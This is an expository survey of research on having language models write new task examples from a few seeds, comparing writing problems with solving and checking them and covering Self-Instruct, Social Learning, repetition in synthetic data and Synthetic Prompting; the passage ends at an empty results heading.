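# Using language models to write new examples from a few given ones, and whether writing examples is easier than solving them

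## Writing a problem, solving it and checking an answer

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Users give it a task by including the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues. A few worked examples in the prompt are often enough to show the model what to do. The model can also use these examples as a pattern for new ones, and researchers now generate practice problems, test questions and training data this way. Several of these methods assume that a model can write a usable problem even when it cannot solve it. If that assumption is right, someone who lacks examples of a task can have a model write problems, then look for the answers elsewhere or do without them.

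### In-context learning

Suppose that a prompt consists of these three lines:

> Sentence: The soup was cold and the waiter forgot us. Mood: bad
>
> Sentence: We laughed all the way home. Mood: good
>
> Sentence: The train left an hour late. Mood:

A capable model continues the last line with "bad". Each sentence here is an input, the mood that belongs to it is its label, and the two finished lines are demonstrations. In-context learning means getting better at a task through what stands in the prompt, while the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay as they were. In symbols, a model M receives k demonstrations and a new input x, and returns a guess ŷ at the label:

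ŷ = M((x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ), x)

Brown, Mann and colleagues made the method widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. They called a prompt zero-shot if it contains only an instruction, one-shot if it adds one demonstration, and few-shot if it adds several, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a few-shot prompt as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs.

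The prompt above also contains a pattern for the inputs. If its third line is deleted, the natural continuation is a new line that begins with "Sentence:" and describes some other small event. The model then writes an example instead of labelling one, although only the place where the prompt stops has changed. To illustrate how little instruction people need, Brown and colleagues included a similar request, in which someone is shown two examples of people acting bravely and asked for a third.

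The request for new examples is usually explicit. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) prompts the model to study some examples, infer their style, answer format and level of reasoning, and return a fixed number of new instructions that resemble the examples without duplicating them. The output format has a slot for the instruction but none for an answer, so the model returns a list of inputs without labels.

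### One word problem, three abilities

In *Can LLMs get help from other LLMs without revealing private information?*, Hartmann, Tran and colleagues (2024) gave a small model a school arithmetic problem. Two thirds of Jana's puppies are Pomeranians, a third of the Pomeranians are girls, and there are 6 Pomeranian girls. How many puppies does Jana have? The small model had to write a similar problem with none of the same details. It wrote one about a bag of marbles in which three quarters are red and the rest are blue. If 21 are red, how many are blue?

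Writing means producing that question. Solving it means finding the label. Since 21 marbles are three quarters of the bag, one quarter is 7, so 7 marbles are blue. Checking means testing an answer that someone else proposed. If that answer is 7, the bag would hold 28 marbles, and three quarters of 28 is 21, so the answer is correct. An answer of 28 is wrong because that is the number of marbles in the whole bag.

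The puppy problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The paper also shows how solving and checking can be separate jobs. Cobbe and colleagues had one model write many candidate solutions to a problem, trained a second model to judge them, and submitted the candidate it ranked highest.

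A model could write the marble problem without working out that the answer is 7. It could copy the outline of the puppy problem (a fraction, a known part, an unknown remainder) and change the nouns and numbers. But the numbers have to fit. With 20 red marbles, the answer would be six and two thirds. The same paper includes a problem whose numbers do not fit. In the original, Raul has $87 and buys 8 comics at $4 each. In the small model's version, Olivia has $222 and buys 28 dogs at $15 each, and the question is how much money she has left. Subtraction still gives a number, but she could not have bought the dogs, which cost $420. To avoid the mistake, the writer would have needed to do most of the arithmetic required to solve the problem.

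A valid input belongs to the task and has a determinate answer, so a written input can fail before anyone tries to solve it. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides a number in an existing problem and asks the solver to recover it. It lists two ways the new problem can fail, even though the intended answer is known in advance. The text may allow several answers, or it may reveal the hidden number.

Reported validity rates also depend on who judges the problems, and automatic judges tend to be lenient. In *Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), an automatic check identified only 40% of the unsolvable problems and rejected about 12% of the solvable ones. In *VeriMath* (2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues had models write exam questions for the Vietnamese Grade 12 curriculum. Their automatic checks accepted a draft for 47 of 50 requirements, while teachers applying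 a strict standard accepted at most 56.8% of the items. The teachers also considered formatting and whether solutions were complete, so the difference is not entirely due to mathematical errors.

Writing a problem is easier to separate from solving it in translation than in arithmetic. If the task is to translate English into Basque, any English sentence can be an input. A model with very poor Basque can write "I went to the store yesterday" as well as any other model can. For this reason, Hartmann and colleagues chose English as the source language in all their translation experiments.

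### Two claims that share a vocabulary

Hartmann and colleagues wrote that for many tasks "it is easier to generate new examples than it is ...". They made this observation in passing, to support a system where a small model writes the problems and a larger one labels them. They did not count how many of the written problems were valid.

A better-known claim sounds much the same. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, start from the intuition that "verification is easier than generation" and define a quantity called the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers on a given set of questions. Let a model g, which may be f itself, rate those answers, and let the ratings decide how much each answer counts, for instance by throwing out the low-rated ones. The gap is the improvement that results:

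gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's ratings) − J(f)

If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 55% of those left after it filters them by its own ratings are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. The questions are fixed in advance, so "generation" here means solving them rather than writing them.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use the word in the same sense, for cases where a model judges an answer more reliably than it produces one. They separate factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. With a factual gap, a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" With a computational gap, a solution is hard to find but quick to test. With an aesthetic gap, a model can prefer better prose than it can write.

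"Generation" therefore refers to the harder task in the claim that checking is easier than solving, and to the easier task in the claim that writing is easier than solving. Neither claim implies the other. In the Basque example, writing is easy but checking is not, because a model that cannot translate into Basque is in a poor position to judge a Basque translation. In Sudoku, checking is easier than solving, since anyone can check a completed grid in a minute, but writing a puzzle may not be. A proper puzzle must have exactly one solution, and a setter who wants to be sure of that has to rule out all the others, which is at least as much work as solving it.

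The claim that writing a problem is easier than solving it is easily confused with the claim that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Both treat solving as the harder task, so both can support the remark that labels are the difficult part of making data. But if checking is easy, the remedy is to sample many answers and keep those that pass, whereas if writing is easy, it is to write many inputs and get the labels from a better source. A measured generation-verification gap supports the first remedy and has no direct bearing on the second.

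*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) uses "generation" in another sense, to mean producing many kinds of text and images. It proposes that models may be able to produce impressive output without a matching ability to understand it, which would run against the idea that judging is easier than producing. How much easier checking is than solving is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the task.

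### What "easier" could mean

The claim that writing is easier than solving has at least four readings, and each needs its own test:

- (a) The share of written inputs that are valid is higher than the share that the model then solves.
- (b) The written inputs help another model, or a later prompt, even when the writer's own labels for them are poor.
- (c) The model can write valid problems that it cannot solve.
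- (d) The model can write problems that defeat other models of similar strength.

The most direct test of whether writing problems is easier than solving them is to compare how often a model writes valid problems with how often it solves them. Suppose a model writes 100 problems, a careful reader finds 90 of them valid, and the model solves 54 of those 90. Its validity rate is 90% and its solving rate is 60%, so writing looks easier. Now suppose a second model writes 100 problems, all about as hard as adding 2 apples to 3. Of these, 99 are valid, and the model solves 95 of the 99, or 96%. Its validity rate is also higher than its solving rate, but it has only shown that it can write trivial sums. The comparison becomes more misleading if we compare the 99% with the model's score on the harder seed examples it was supposed to imitate. If that score is 40%, the gap is 59 points, mostly because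 the written problems are easier than the seeds. The grading also favors writing, because a writer can choose any valid problem, including the safest, while a solver must correctly answer the one it is given.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write tasks, inputs and outputs, and one of the authors judged a sample of 200. The input was appropriate in 79% of cases and the output was correct in 58%. Two problems make this 21-point gap hard to interpret. First, some outputs were wrong because the task or input was already faulty. All the parts were valid in 54% of cases, so when the task and input were both sound, the output was correct at least 68% of the time (54 out of at most 79). Second, for classification tasks, about a fifth of the total, the model chose the label first and wrote an input to match, so the output figure for those tasks does not measure solving.

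Language models can also write problems that are too easy. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two reading-comprehension tests. After several rounds of rewriting the prompts and filtering the results, 72.8% of the questions were valid for a test about negation and 88.7% for a test about quantities, but the recreated tests were less challenging for language models than the human-written originals. Filtering may make generated problems easier in general. *FLAMES* (2025), a study of synthetic mathematics data, warns that filters meant to remove unsolvable problems can also remove legitimate hard ones. A stricter filter would then raise the validity rate but lower the difficulty.

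Reading (b) is about whether the written inputs are useful, rather than how the rates compare. We can test this by measuring performance on the original task with and without them. A gain alone is weak evidence, since it might come from good labels supplied by a stronger model, so it helps to have a control in which real inputs get labels from the same source. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) includes a similar comparison. Models wrote four examples to accompany the definition of a category, then labelled new items with the definition and examples in the prompt. The models' own examples never beat real items labelled by the same model by more than 0.001 bits of information, and for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-70B they did worse. Usefulness is probably the standard that matters most to people who build these systems, and a set of inputs can meet it even if a fair number of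 them are defective.

Reading (c) is an existence claim, and without a strict notion of validity it is trivial. Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, point out that a few lines of code can pose an open problem, such as finding a cycle in the Collatz sequence (a simple number process that mathematicians have studied for decades). Anyone can write such a question without being able to answer it, but nobody knows whether a new cycle exists. So the test requires someone other than the writer to establish that the problem has an answer. It also requires more than one attempt by the writer, or else an occasional slip will pass for inability. Many data pipelines cannot supply this evidence even in principle. As *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) observes, if a model writes a problem and then supplies its official solution, the problem is one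 that the model can solve. (Strictly, that holds only when the solution is correct.)

Still, there is some evidence that models can write solvable problems that they fail to solve themselves. In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), this happened with about 4.2% of the programming-contest problems that models wrote. *AutoCode* also argues that setting a contest problem involves every difficulty of solving one, and more. These claims are compatible, because writing good problems can be harder than solving them overall, with a small share of exceptions.

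Reading (d), defeating one's peers, is the most demanding standard. Henniger and Poesia had 18 models set puzzles for one another. A setter won a round only if its own solution was correct and its opponent failed. Setters failed to win 83.7% of the time, and Henniger and Poesia concluded that creating good puzzles is substantially harder than solving them. Much of that result comes from the scoring rule. In 55.6% of all rounds the puzzle was sound but the opponent solved it, which reading (a) would count as successful writing. A setter's score also falls when its opponents improve, even if its puzzles stay the same. The experiment provides good evidence about writing hard problems but rather little about writing ordinary ones.

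### What becomes of a written input

There are three ways to use an input that a model has written without a label. The one that takes the least work is to put it in a prompt unlabelled. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) discusses experiments in which prompts containing problems without solutions improved performance substantially, possibly because the problems help a model recover a task it met in training. Only the quality of the written inputs matters here, because there are no labels to get wrong.

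Another option is for the writer to label its own input. A guessed label that is used as if it were correct is called a pseudo-label. The term also covers guesses about inputs that people wrote. *From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts* (2025) has a model label existing inputs, guided by examples from a different task, and then uses the results as demonstrations. A model that writes good inputs but is bad at solving them will still produce unreliable pseudo-labels, because labelling an input means solving it. A model's labels can also contradict what it was trying to write. In the experiments of *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, three models each wrote two examples of absurdism and two examples of something else. Given only the definition, each then labelled all four as absurdist. Either the writing or the labelling was wrong, and the disagreement alone does not show which.

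The remaining option is to have a stronger model label the input, as Hartmann and colleagues did. This is most useful when the model that writes the problems is weak at solving them. A stronger model could write the problems as well, but Hartmann and colleagues used the small model for privacy, because only it could be given access to the personal details in the original problem.

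## Early evidence that models can continue a list of examples

In 2021, a year after GPT-3 made few-shot prompting popular, researchers at Google tried it in reverse by giving a language model a label and asking for a matching input. Over the next two years, other groups had models write text for a separate classifier to label, invent whole tasks, and replace private examples with made-up ones. The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. Some of the problems the researchers found still matter, and one of them, repetition, was still being measured in late 2026.

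### Writing an input to fit a label

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Zero-Label Language Learning*, called their method Unsupervised Data Generation. The prompt contains up to 32 real inputs without labels, followed by a description of the label that the new input should have. For film reviews, one prompt shows a review under the heading "Sample Movie Review" and ends with the heading "Negative Movie Review". The model then writes a negative review. Given k unlabelled inputs and a wanted label y, the model M draws a new input:

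x_new ~ M(x₁, …, xₖ, y)

The model only writes text for a given label and never has to classify anything. Wang and colleagues had reason to expect this to suit it better, because language models learn from web pages, where a label often comes before its text, as when a film review follows its star rating. Writing a review for a given rating follows that familiar order, whereas guessing the rating from the review reverses it.

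The model-written inputs, each paired with the label used to prompt for it, became training data for a second model. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, a model trained this way scored 78.1 on average. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with few-shot prompting, and the best earlier system trained on real labels scored 89.3. Adding model-written examples to the real training data raised a large model's score from 89.3 to 90.4, just above the human score of 89.8.

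The comparison with GPT-3 is uneven because Wang and colleagues adjusted their model's weights for each test, while GPT-3 was only prompted. They also used scores on labelled development data to choose which version of each trained model to submit, so the process did use some labels. The written data helped most on tests where GPT-3 scored near chance, such as judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (67.5 against GPT-3's 49.4). On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, GPT-3 scored higher, with 92.0 against 80.4.

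Their experiments on six text-classification datasets offer a better comparison, because the same language model both labelled items and wrote examples. When it labelled the test items directly, it averaged 74.5%. When it wrote training examples for a smaller classifier, the classifier averaged 86.9%. Most of this 12-point gain probably came from training a classifier at all, rather than from writing being easier than labelling, because the same kind of classifier reached 86.7% with a small number of real labels and a supply of unlabelled text. The result still shows that written examples could replace the real labels.

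The method needed seed examples to work well. With no sample review in the prompt, the final accuracy on film reviews was 64.2%. One sample raised it to 91.3%, four to 95.9%, and 32 to 96.3%. The samples had no labels, so they only gave the model information about what a review in this collection looks like.

Some of the generated inputs did not match the label specified in the prompt, so Wang and colleagues dropped an example from training whenever the classifier confidently predicted a different label. They set the confidence threshold very high at first, when the classifier was still poor, and lowered it as the classifier improved. On a dataset of Wikipedia topics, this raised accuracy from 96.5% to 99.2%.

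### Writing first and labelling afterwards

He, Nassar and colleagues (2022), in *Generate, Annotate, and Learn*, argued for the opposite order, in which a language model writes text without a target label and a separate classifier labels it afterwards. They used GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to write the text. In the main experiments, they did not prompt it with seed examples but trained it further on each task's inputs, with the labels removed, and sampled from it until they had up to 40 times as much text as the original training set. RoBERTa-large, a strong classifier trained on the real data, then gave each input a probability for every class (say, 80% positive and 20% negative) instead of a single label.

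A small student model trained on both the original and the model-written text averaged 84.3 on GLUE, an older collection of language tests. The same student averaged 81.5 when it learned from the classifier's judgements of the original text alone. The classifier averaged 86.5, so adding the model-written text closed more than half of the gap between the student and the classifier.

He and colleagues also tested the label-first order directly by training GPT-2 to write text for a given class. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a classifier trained only on real data scored 78.8. Adding the written examples with their intended labels lowered the score to 74.4, but adding the same examples with labels assigned by a classifier raised it to 81.0. Three other tasks showed the same pattern.

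This is good early evidence that a model can write useful inputs even when their intended labels are unreliable. It is weaker evidence on whether writing is easier than solving, because the better labels came from a different model that had learned from real labels. It also seems to conflict with the success of Unsupervised Data Generation, which kept the requested labels. The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 was much worse at writing examples and more often wrote ones that didn't match the requested class. An earlier study that He and colleagues cite found the same weakness in GPT-2.

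A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to in-context learning. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was given four labelled examples and wrote twelve more, including the labels. With all sixteen in the prompt, it averaged 78.5% on four tasks, compared with 77.3% with only the four real examples, 78.2% with eight real ones and 79.4% with sixteen real ones. Adding the twelve written examples improved the average slightly more than adding four real ones, although differences this small are close to the margin of error. GPT-J needed at least four real examples before it could write valid new ones.

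### Inventing the task as well

Both of these methods start from a task that somebody has already defined. In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues (a different Wang, at the University of Washington) had GPT-3 invent the tasks too. They and their labmates wrote a pool of 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. They then repeated four steps:

1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two from GPT-3's earlier output, and have GPT-3 continue the list.
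2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction describes a classification task.
3. Have GPT-3 write inputs and outputs for the instruction.
4. Remove faulty or repetitive material and add the rest to the pool.

The filter in the last step used ROUGE-L, which measures overlap by the longest series of words two texts share in the same order. An instruction entered the pool only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction already there. Wang and colleagues also removed instructions that mentioned things like images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process, and examples that gave different outputs for the same input. None of these checks tested whether an output was correct. The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples.

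For most tasks, GPT-3 wrote the input first and then the output. For classification tasks, this order produced data skewed toward some labels. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore put the label first for classification tasks, much as in Unsupervised Data Generation, and had GPT-3 write an input for each possible label so that every class appeared.

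In the human audit mentioned earlier, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but the inputs and outputs passed less often. Although many outputs were wrong, training GPT-3 on the data raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8.

The starting score was so low because GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and not stop when it should. Much of the gain must have come from learning what a response looks like, which even examples with wrong answers show. Correct answers still helped. Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs but had a stronger version of InstructGPT rewrite all the outputs, and GPT-3 trained on the corrected data did 10% better in a human evaluation. The inputs GPT-3 wrote were therefore worth labelling properly, even though its own labels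 were often wrong.

### Eight teachers and a student

These experiments mostly used model-written examples to train a model. *Social Learning* (Mohtashami, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023) instead put such examples in a prompt and compared them with the real examples they imitated, which tests much more directly whether a model can continue a list of demonstrations.

*Social Learning* aimed to protect privacy, as did the same group's later work with a small and a large model. Suppose several people have sorted their text messages into spam and ordinary messages. These labelled messages would help a new user's phone filter spam, but few people would agree to share them. In *Social Learning*, each person's data belongs to a teacher, a language model that may read the data but not pass it on. The student is a language model with no data of its own. The teachers write artificial examples, which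 the student uses as demonstrations.

There were eight teachers, and each received a random share of the dataset. To write an example, a teacher put some of its private examples in a prompt with no instruction at all and let the model continue. It sampled several continuations and kept those with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t, it is:

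perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log pₜ)

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text. Choosing candidates with low perplexity removes garbled text, but it also favors the most predictable examples. The system then picked n of the remaining candidates at random for the student's prompt.

The teachers and the student all used PaLM 2-S, a version of Google's PaLM 2. Mohtashami and colleagues ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. They compared the written examples with no examples and with n original examples from one teacher, which would break the privacy rule. The tasks were GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems; BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage; Lambada, where the model supplies the missing last word of a text; spam detection, with and without the class names in the prompt; and random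 insertion, where the model removes stray punctuation from the middle of a word.

| Task (accuracy, %) | No examples | 1 original | 1 written | 16 original | 16 written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 63.6 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| BoolQ | 68.1 | 89.8 | 70.5 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Lambada | 69.8 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Random insertion | 22.0 | 55.6 | 53.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| SMS spam | 14.2 | 59.1 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 88.0 |
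| SMS spam, classes named | 92.7 | 94.3 | 92.6 | 97.0 | 91.1 |

With sixteen examples, Mohtashami and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between model-written and original examples on four of the six tests. The other two tests, both versions of spam detection, showed a significant difference.

The apparent success on GSM8K, the greatest of any task, may owe more to format than to correct examples. Writing a correct arithmetic example requires solving the problem, but some of the written solutions were wrong without lowering the student's score, perhaps because the student took mainly the format from its demonstrations and relied on its own arithmetic. The zero in the first column also reflects format, since GSM8K marks the final answer with four hash signs and a student that has never seen this convention fails every problem. Once a sentence in the prompt explained the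 convention, the student scored 16.4% with no examples. Much of the remaining improvement comes from seeing solutions written out step by step.

The student scored 63.6% with either one or sixteen original examples. Since fifteen more original examples didn't improve the score, this task is a poor test of whether model-written examples are worse. Random insertion is a better test, because the score rose from 55.6% to 73.5% as the number of original examples grew. With eight examples, the model-written ones did clearly worse, at 69.2% against 74.5%. With sixteen, the gap was only about a point.

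On BoolQ, the teachers sometimes wrote invalid questions that had no yes/no answer, such as a question that asks for a name. Such a question misrepresents the task when it is the student's only demonstration. Results with one written example therefore varied a great deal between runs, and the average was barely above the score with no examples. With sixteen written examples, a few bad questions had little effect, and the student reached 90.0%.

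Mohtashami and colleagues then used a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, for the teachers and kept PaLM 2-S as the student. With four original examples, the small model solved only 19.2% of GSM8K problems. When it wrote four examples for the larger student, the student scored 63.9%, about the same as with four originals. This is consistent with writing useful examples being easier than solving them, but GSM8K scores depend little on which examples are given, which weakens the evidence here too. On random insertion, the student scored 51.5% with four examples from the small model, compared with 69.7% with originals, so examples from a weak model can lower the student's score when their content matters.

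The teachers copied a private example word for word in fewer than 0.1% of cases. To look for subtler leaks, Mohtashami and colleagues planted an invented secret, such as a four-digit code, in every teacher's data. They then measured the probability that the student's model assigned to the secret when given the examples the teachers had written, and ranked it against 999 similar secrets they had not planted. The planted secret's average rank was between 435 and 467, compared with about 500 if nothing had leaked. It ranked first in 3% to 8% of trials, which Mohtashami and colleagues described as low, though the rate expected by chance is 0.1%.

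### One class crowds out the other

The spam examples were skewed, as Self-Instruct's grammar sentences were. When PaLM 2-S continued a list, it wrote ordinary messages more readily than spam. On BoolQ it strongly favored questions whose answer is yes. The skewed spam examples lowered the student's score when the prompt named the two classes, from 92.7% with no demonstrations to 91.1% with sixteen model-written ones.

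A moderate skew has a large effect on a short prompt. Suppose nine in ten of the messages a model writes are ordinary and the rest are spam. If the prompt contains four messages picked at random, the student will see no spam about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), compared with one time in sixteen if the classes were balanced.

Skew probably also explains the oddest figures in the table, where one written example gives 90.2% on spam and one original gives only 59.1%. In this version of the task, the student has to infer the class names from its demonstrations. If it sees only a spam message, it tends to label ordinary messages "ham", a common term among researchers, instead of "not spam". A written example was usually an ordinary message labeled "not spam", which makes the other class name easy to guess. With more examples, the originals showed both labels and the advantage disappeared.

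Mohtashami and colleagues also tried having each teacher vote for the candidate its model considered most probable, given some private examples the teacher had held back. With a moderate number of demonstrations, this improved results on most tasks. On spam, it worsened the skew and generally lowered accuracy, because the model also considered ordinary messages more probable and the votes went to them. Having a teacher write an instruction worked better. On the version without class names, the student scored 92.9% with PaLM 2-S's instructions and 86.5% with eight written examples. But on GSM8K, PaLM 2-S's instructions did not convey the answer format, and the student scored zero.

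Choosing the label before writing the input is an obvious way to avoid skew, since the user can request equal numbers of each class. But the experiments with GPT-2 show that the text may not fit the label. When He and colleagues relabelled the text that GPT-2 had written for particular classes, it was about as useful as text written without a specified class. This suggests requesting each class in turn to get variety, then using a good classifier to label each example. The classifier must be better at labelling text than the language model is at writing text that fits the requested label.

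### Why large batches repeat themselves

A model can write the same good example many times. Suppose that a particular question about photosynthesis has a 5% chance of appearing whenever someone asks a model for a biology question. In 200 separate requests, it will turn up about ten times. Each request starts with an empty context, so the model has no record of its earlier answers. More generally, if idea i has probability qᵢ on every request, the chance that request n produces a new idea is

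Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

which falls as n grows. The more examples we already have, the less likely the next one is to be new.

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how often GPT-5-mini, a lightweight OpenAI model, repeats itself across batches. They asked for five exam questions in introductory biology and computer science, cleared the context, and repeated this 200 times. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The rate was 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so it depended heavily on the subject. All three figures come from single runs.

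To find near-duplicates, Lingo and Chhajer turned each text into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and counted pairs with a similarity above 0.85. Such thresholds can overstate repetition. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used a threshold of 0.8 and reported that different language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) later found that 20% to 32% of answers with different ideas also passed that threshold, because they answered the same prompt. Some of the 34% may likewise be different questions about the same topic.

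*Invent a Dataset* (Singh, Djurisic and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading models for datasets of 2,000 to 20,000 examples, giving them a description of the task but no seed examples. In samples of 2,000 prompts, between 6.2% and 19.2% were word-for-word repeats. As the dataset grew, the rate rose from 9.6% to 12.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol but stayed near 8% for Claude Opus 5. Singh and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because they work for Adaption, a company whose own data-writing service produced no exact duplicates in the same test. Still, the results show that models newer than GPT-3 and PaLM 2 also repeat examples.

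Later training may make the problem worse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of it to the people who rate answers during training, who tend to prefer familiar-sounding text that models then learn to produce. Raising the temperature, a setting that gives less probable words a better chance, is not enough to fix this. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that models still produced similar answers at high temperatures, and that the fixed markers around chat messages contributed to the sameness.

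Varying the seeds is one way to get different examples. Self-Instruct drew a new set of eight instructions each time, and the teachers in *Social Learning* had different private examples to imitate. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) changes the number of seeds to control how varied the new GSM8K problems are, since with a single seed every new problem is a variant of the same original.

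A simpler remedy is to ask for many examples in one request, so that the model can see what it has already written. In *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), asking for twenty examples at a time instead of one reduced repetitive phrasing by 25% to 28%, and classifiers trained on the examples did better overall. When Singh and colleagues requested medical questions one at a time, their measure of diversity fell almost to zero for every model, and it generally rose with the number of questions per request. Zhang and colleagues also have the model state a probability for each answer, but in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), this did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers at once.

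A dataset of many thousands of examples will not fit in one request, so the model needs a record of earlier ones. Lingo and Chhajer stored an embedding of every accepted item and rejected new items that were too similar. They also rewrote the prompt for each batch to list the ten latest items, the most common topics and the neglected ones. With this system, near-duplicates between the first and last batches fell from 34% to zero. The method partly guaranteed that zero, because the filter and the measurement used the same threshold. The rejection rate is better evidence that the rewritten prompts helped. For exam questions, the filter rejected 15.5% of candidates with a fixed prompt and 8.1% with the changing one. For packaging ideas from Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 30.1% to 11.0%.

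Strict filtering can leave too few examples for training. At the 0.85 threshold, Lingo and Chhajer had only 54 exam questions left to train a classifier that sorts questions by topic, and the classifier scored 12.7 out of 100. With a looser threshold of 0.90, they had 164 questions and the classifier scored 44.9.

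## Synthetic Prompting: writing a question to fit a chain of reasoning

Self-Instruct and *Social Learning* had models write new examples by imitating old ones, and neither method checked whether a new arithmetic problem had an answer. Such a check hardly matters for a spam message, which only has to look like spam, but a word problem must supply every number its solution needs. In *Synthetic Prompting*, Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023) had a model write the reasoning first and then a question to fit it. They began with two, four or eight seed examples and ended with eight new demonstrations, which they put in the prompt of the same model, text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT.

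Each example pairs a question with a short computer program that calculates the answer. In this format, called PAL, the model writes out the steps and the computer does the arithmetic. With four seed examples in its prompt, text-davinci-003 solved 73.1% of GSM8K problems this way. It solved 62.2% when it reasoned in ordinary sentences and 16.1% when it gave only the answer.

### From a topic word to a question

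Shao and colleagues call the first half of the method the backward process because the question comes last. The process starts with a topic word drawn at random from a list of up to 1,000 nouns that the model produced. The topic keeps the questions varied, since a problem about tax needs different reasoning from one about speed.

The method also draws a target number of steps, where a step is one line of code. For arithmetic, the target ranges from the length of the shortest seed program to four lines more than the longest. If the seed programs have 4 to 9 lines, the target is between 4 and 13. The model then writes a program of that length about the topic, numbering the lines to keep count, and then writes a question that the program answers.

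One of the questions in the paper has the topic word "office". It describes a room that is 20 feet wide, 30 feet long and 10 feet high. The room has two windows, each 5 feet by 6, and a door that is 3 feet by 8. What is the total area of the walls? The program behind it might have looked like this (the question is from the paper, but the code is a reconstruction):

```
1   width = 20
2   length = 30
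3   height = 10
4   window_width = 5
5   window_height = 6
6   door_width = 3
7   door_height = 8
8   walls = 2 * (width + length) * height
9   windows = 2 * window_width * window_height
10  door = door_width * door_height
11  answer = walls - windows - door
```

Line 8 gives 1,000 square feet, line 9 gives 60 and line 10 gives 24, so the answer is 916. To write the question, the model only has to put the measurements into words and ask for the result of the last line. If it had written the question first, it could easily have asked for the area of the walls without mentioning their height. A program can't run unless every quantity in it has a value, so a question that states all of those values will usually have an answer. This is a form of answer-first construction, in which the writer works out the solution before writing the problem.

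Simple filters then remove questions that are duplicates, repeat a five-word sequence, or do not mention the topic word, but they cannot detect questions that make no sense.

### Solving the question again

The wording of the model's question may not match its program. The office question, for example, doesn't make explicit that the windows and door should be subtracted. In the second half of the method, the forward process, the model therefore solves the question afresh. Its prompt contains the seed examples and the new question but not the original program, which is discarded. Shao and colleagues found that the new programs were more precise and fitted the question better, because the model wrote them with the question in its prompt.

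The model writes m programs for each question, and the computer runs them to get the answers a₁, …, aₘ. The question survives only if more than half of the answers are the same:

keep the question if max over a of #{i : aᵢ = a} > m/2

Shao and colleagues used m = 3, so two programs had to agree. Suppose that two of the programs for the office question subtract the openings and give 916, while the third forgets them and gives 1,000. The method keeps the question and labels it with the shorter of the two programs that gave 916. If two programs had forgotten the openings, the label would have been a program that gives 1,000. The method would not have detected the error, because it does not compare the majority answer with the original program's answer.

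A little arithmetic shows what a vote of this kind can and cannot do. If each program independently reaches a particular answer with probability p, the chance that at least two of the three reach it is

3p² − 2p³

For a question that the model gets right 73% of the time, this comes to 82%, but for a hard question that it gets right 30% of the time, only 22%. The vote therefore removes many good questions because they are difficult. It can also keep bad questions, such as one with missing information and so no right answer. If 60% of the programs make the same assumption about what is missing, the question passes with a probability of 65%.

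### Choosing eight demonstrations

Shao and colleagues ran the two processes 1,000 times for each set of seeds, producing up to 1,000 questions, and chose eight for the prompt. They embedded the examples, grouped them into eight clusters and took the example with the longest program from each. For instance, the office question might be in a cluster with others about rooms and gardens and be chosen because it needs more steps than they do. The clusters keep the demonstrations varied, and they preferred long programs because of earlier evidence that complex demonstrations help models reason.

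This selection step accounts for much of the method's success. With four seeds, eight written examples picked at random scored 73.1% on GSM8K, the same as the four seeds alone. The longest examples overall scored 74.3%, and the longest from each cluster scored 75.3%.

### Results on seven datasets

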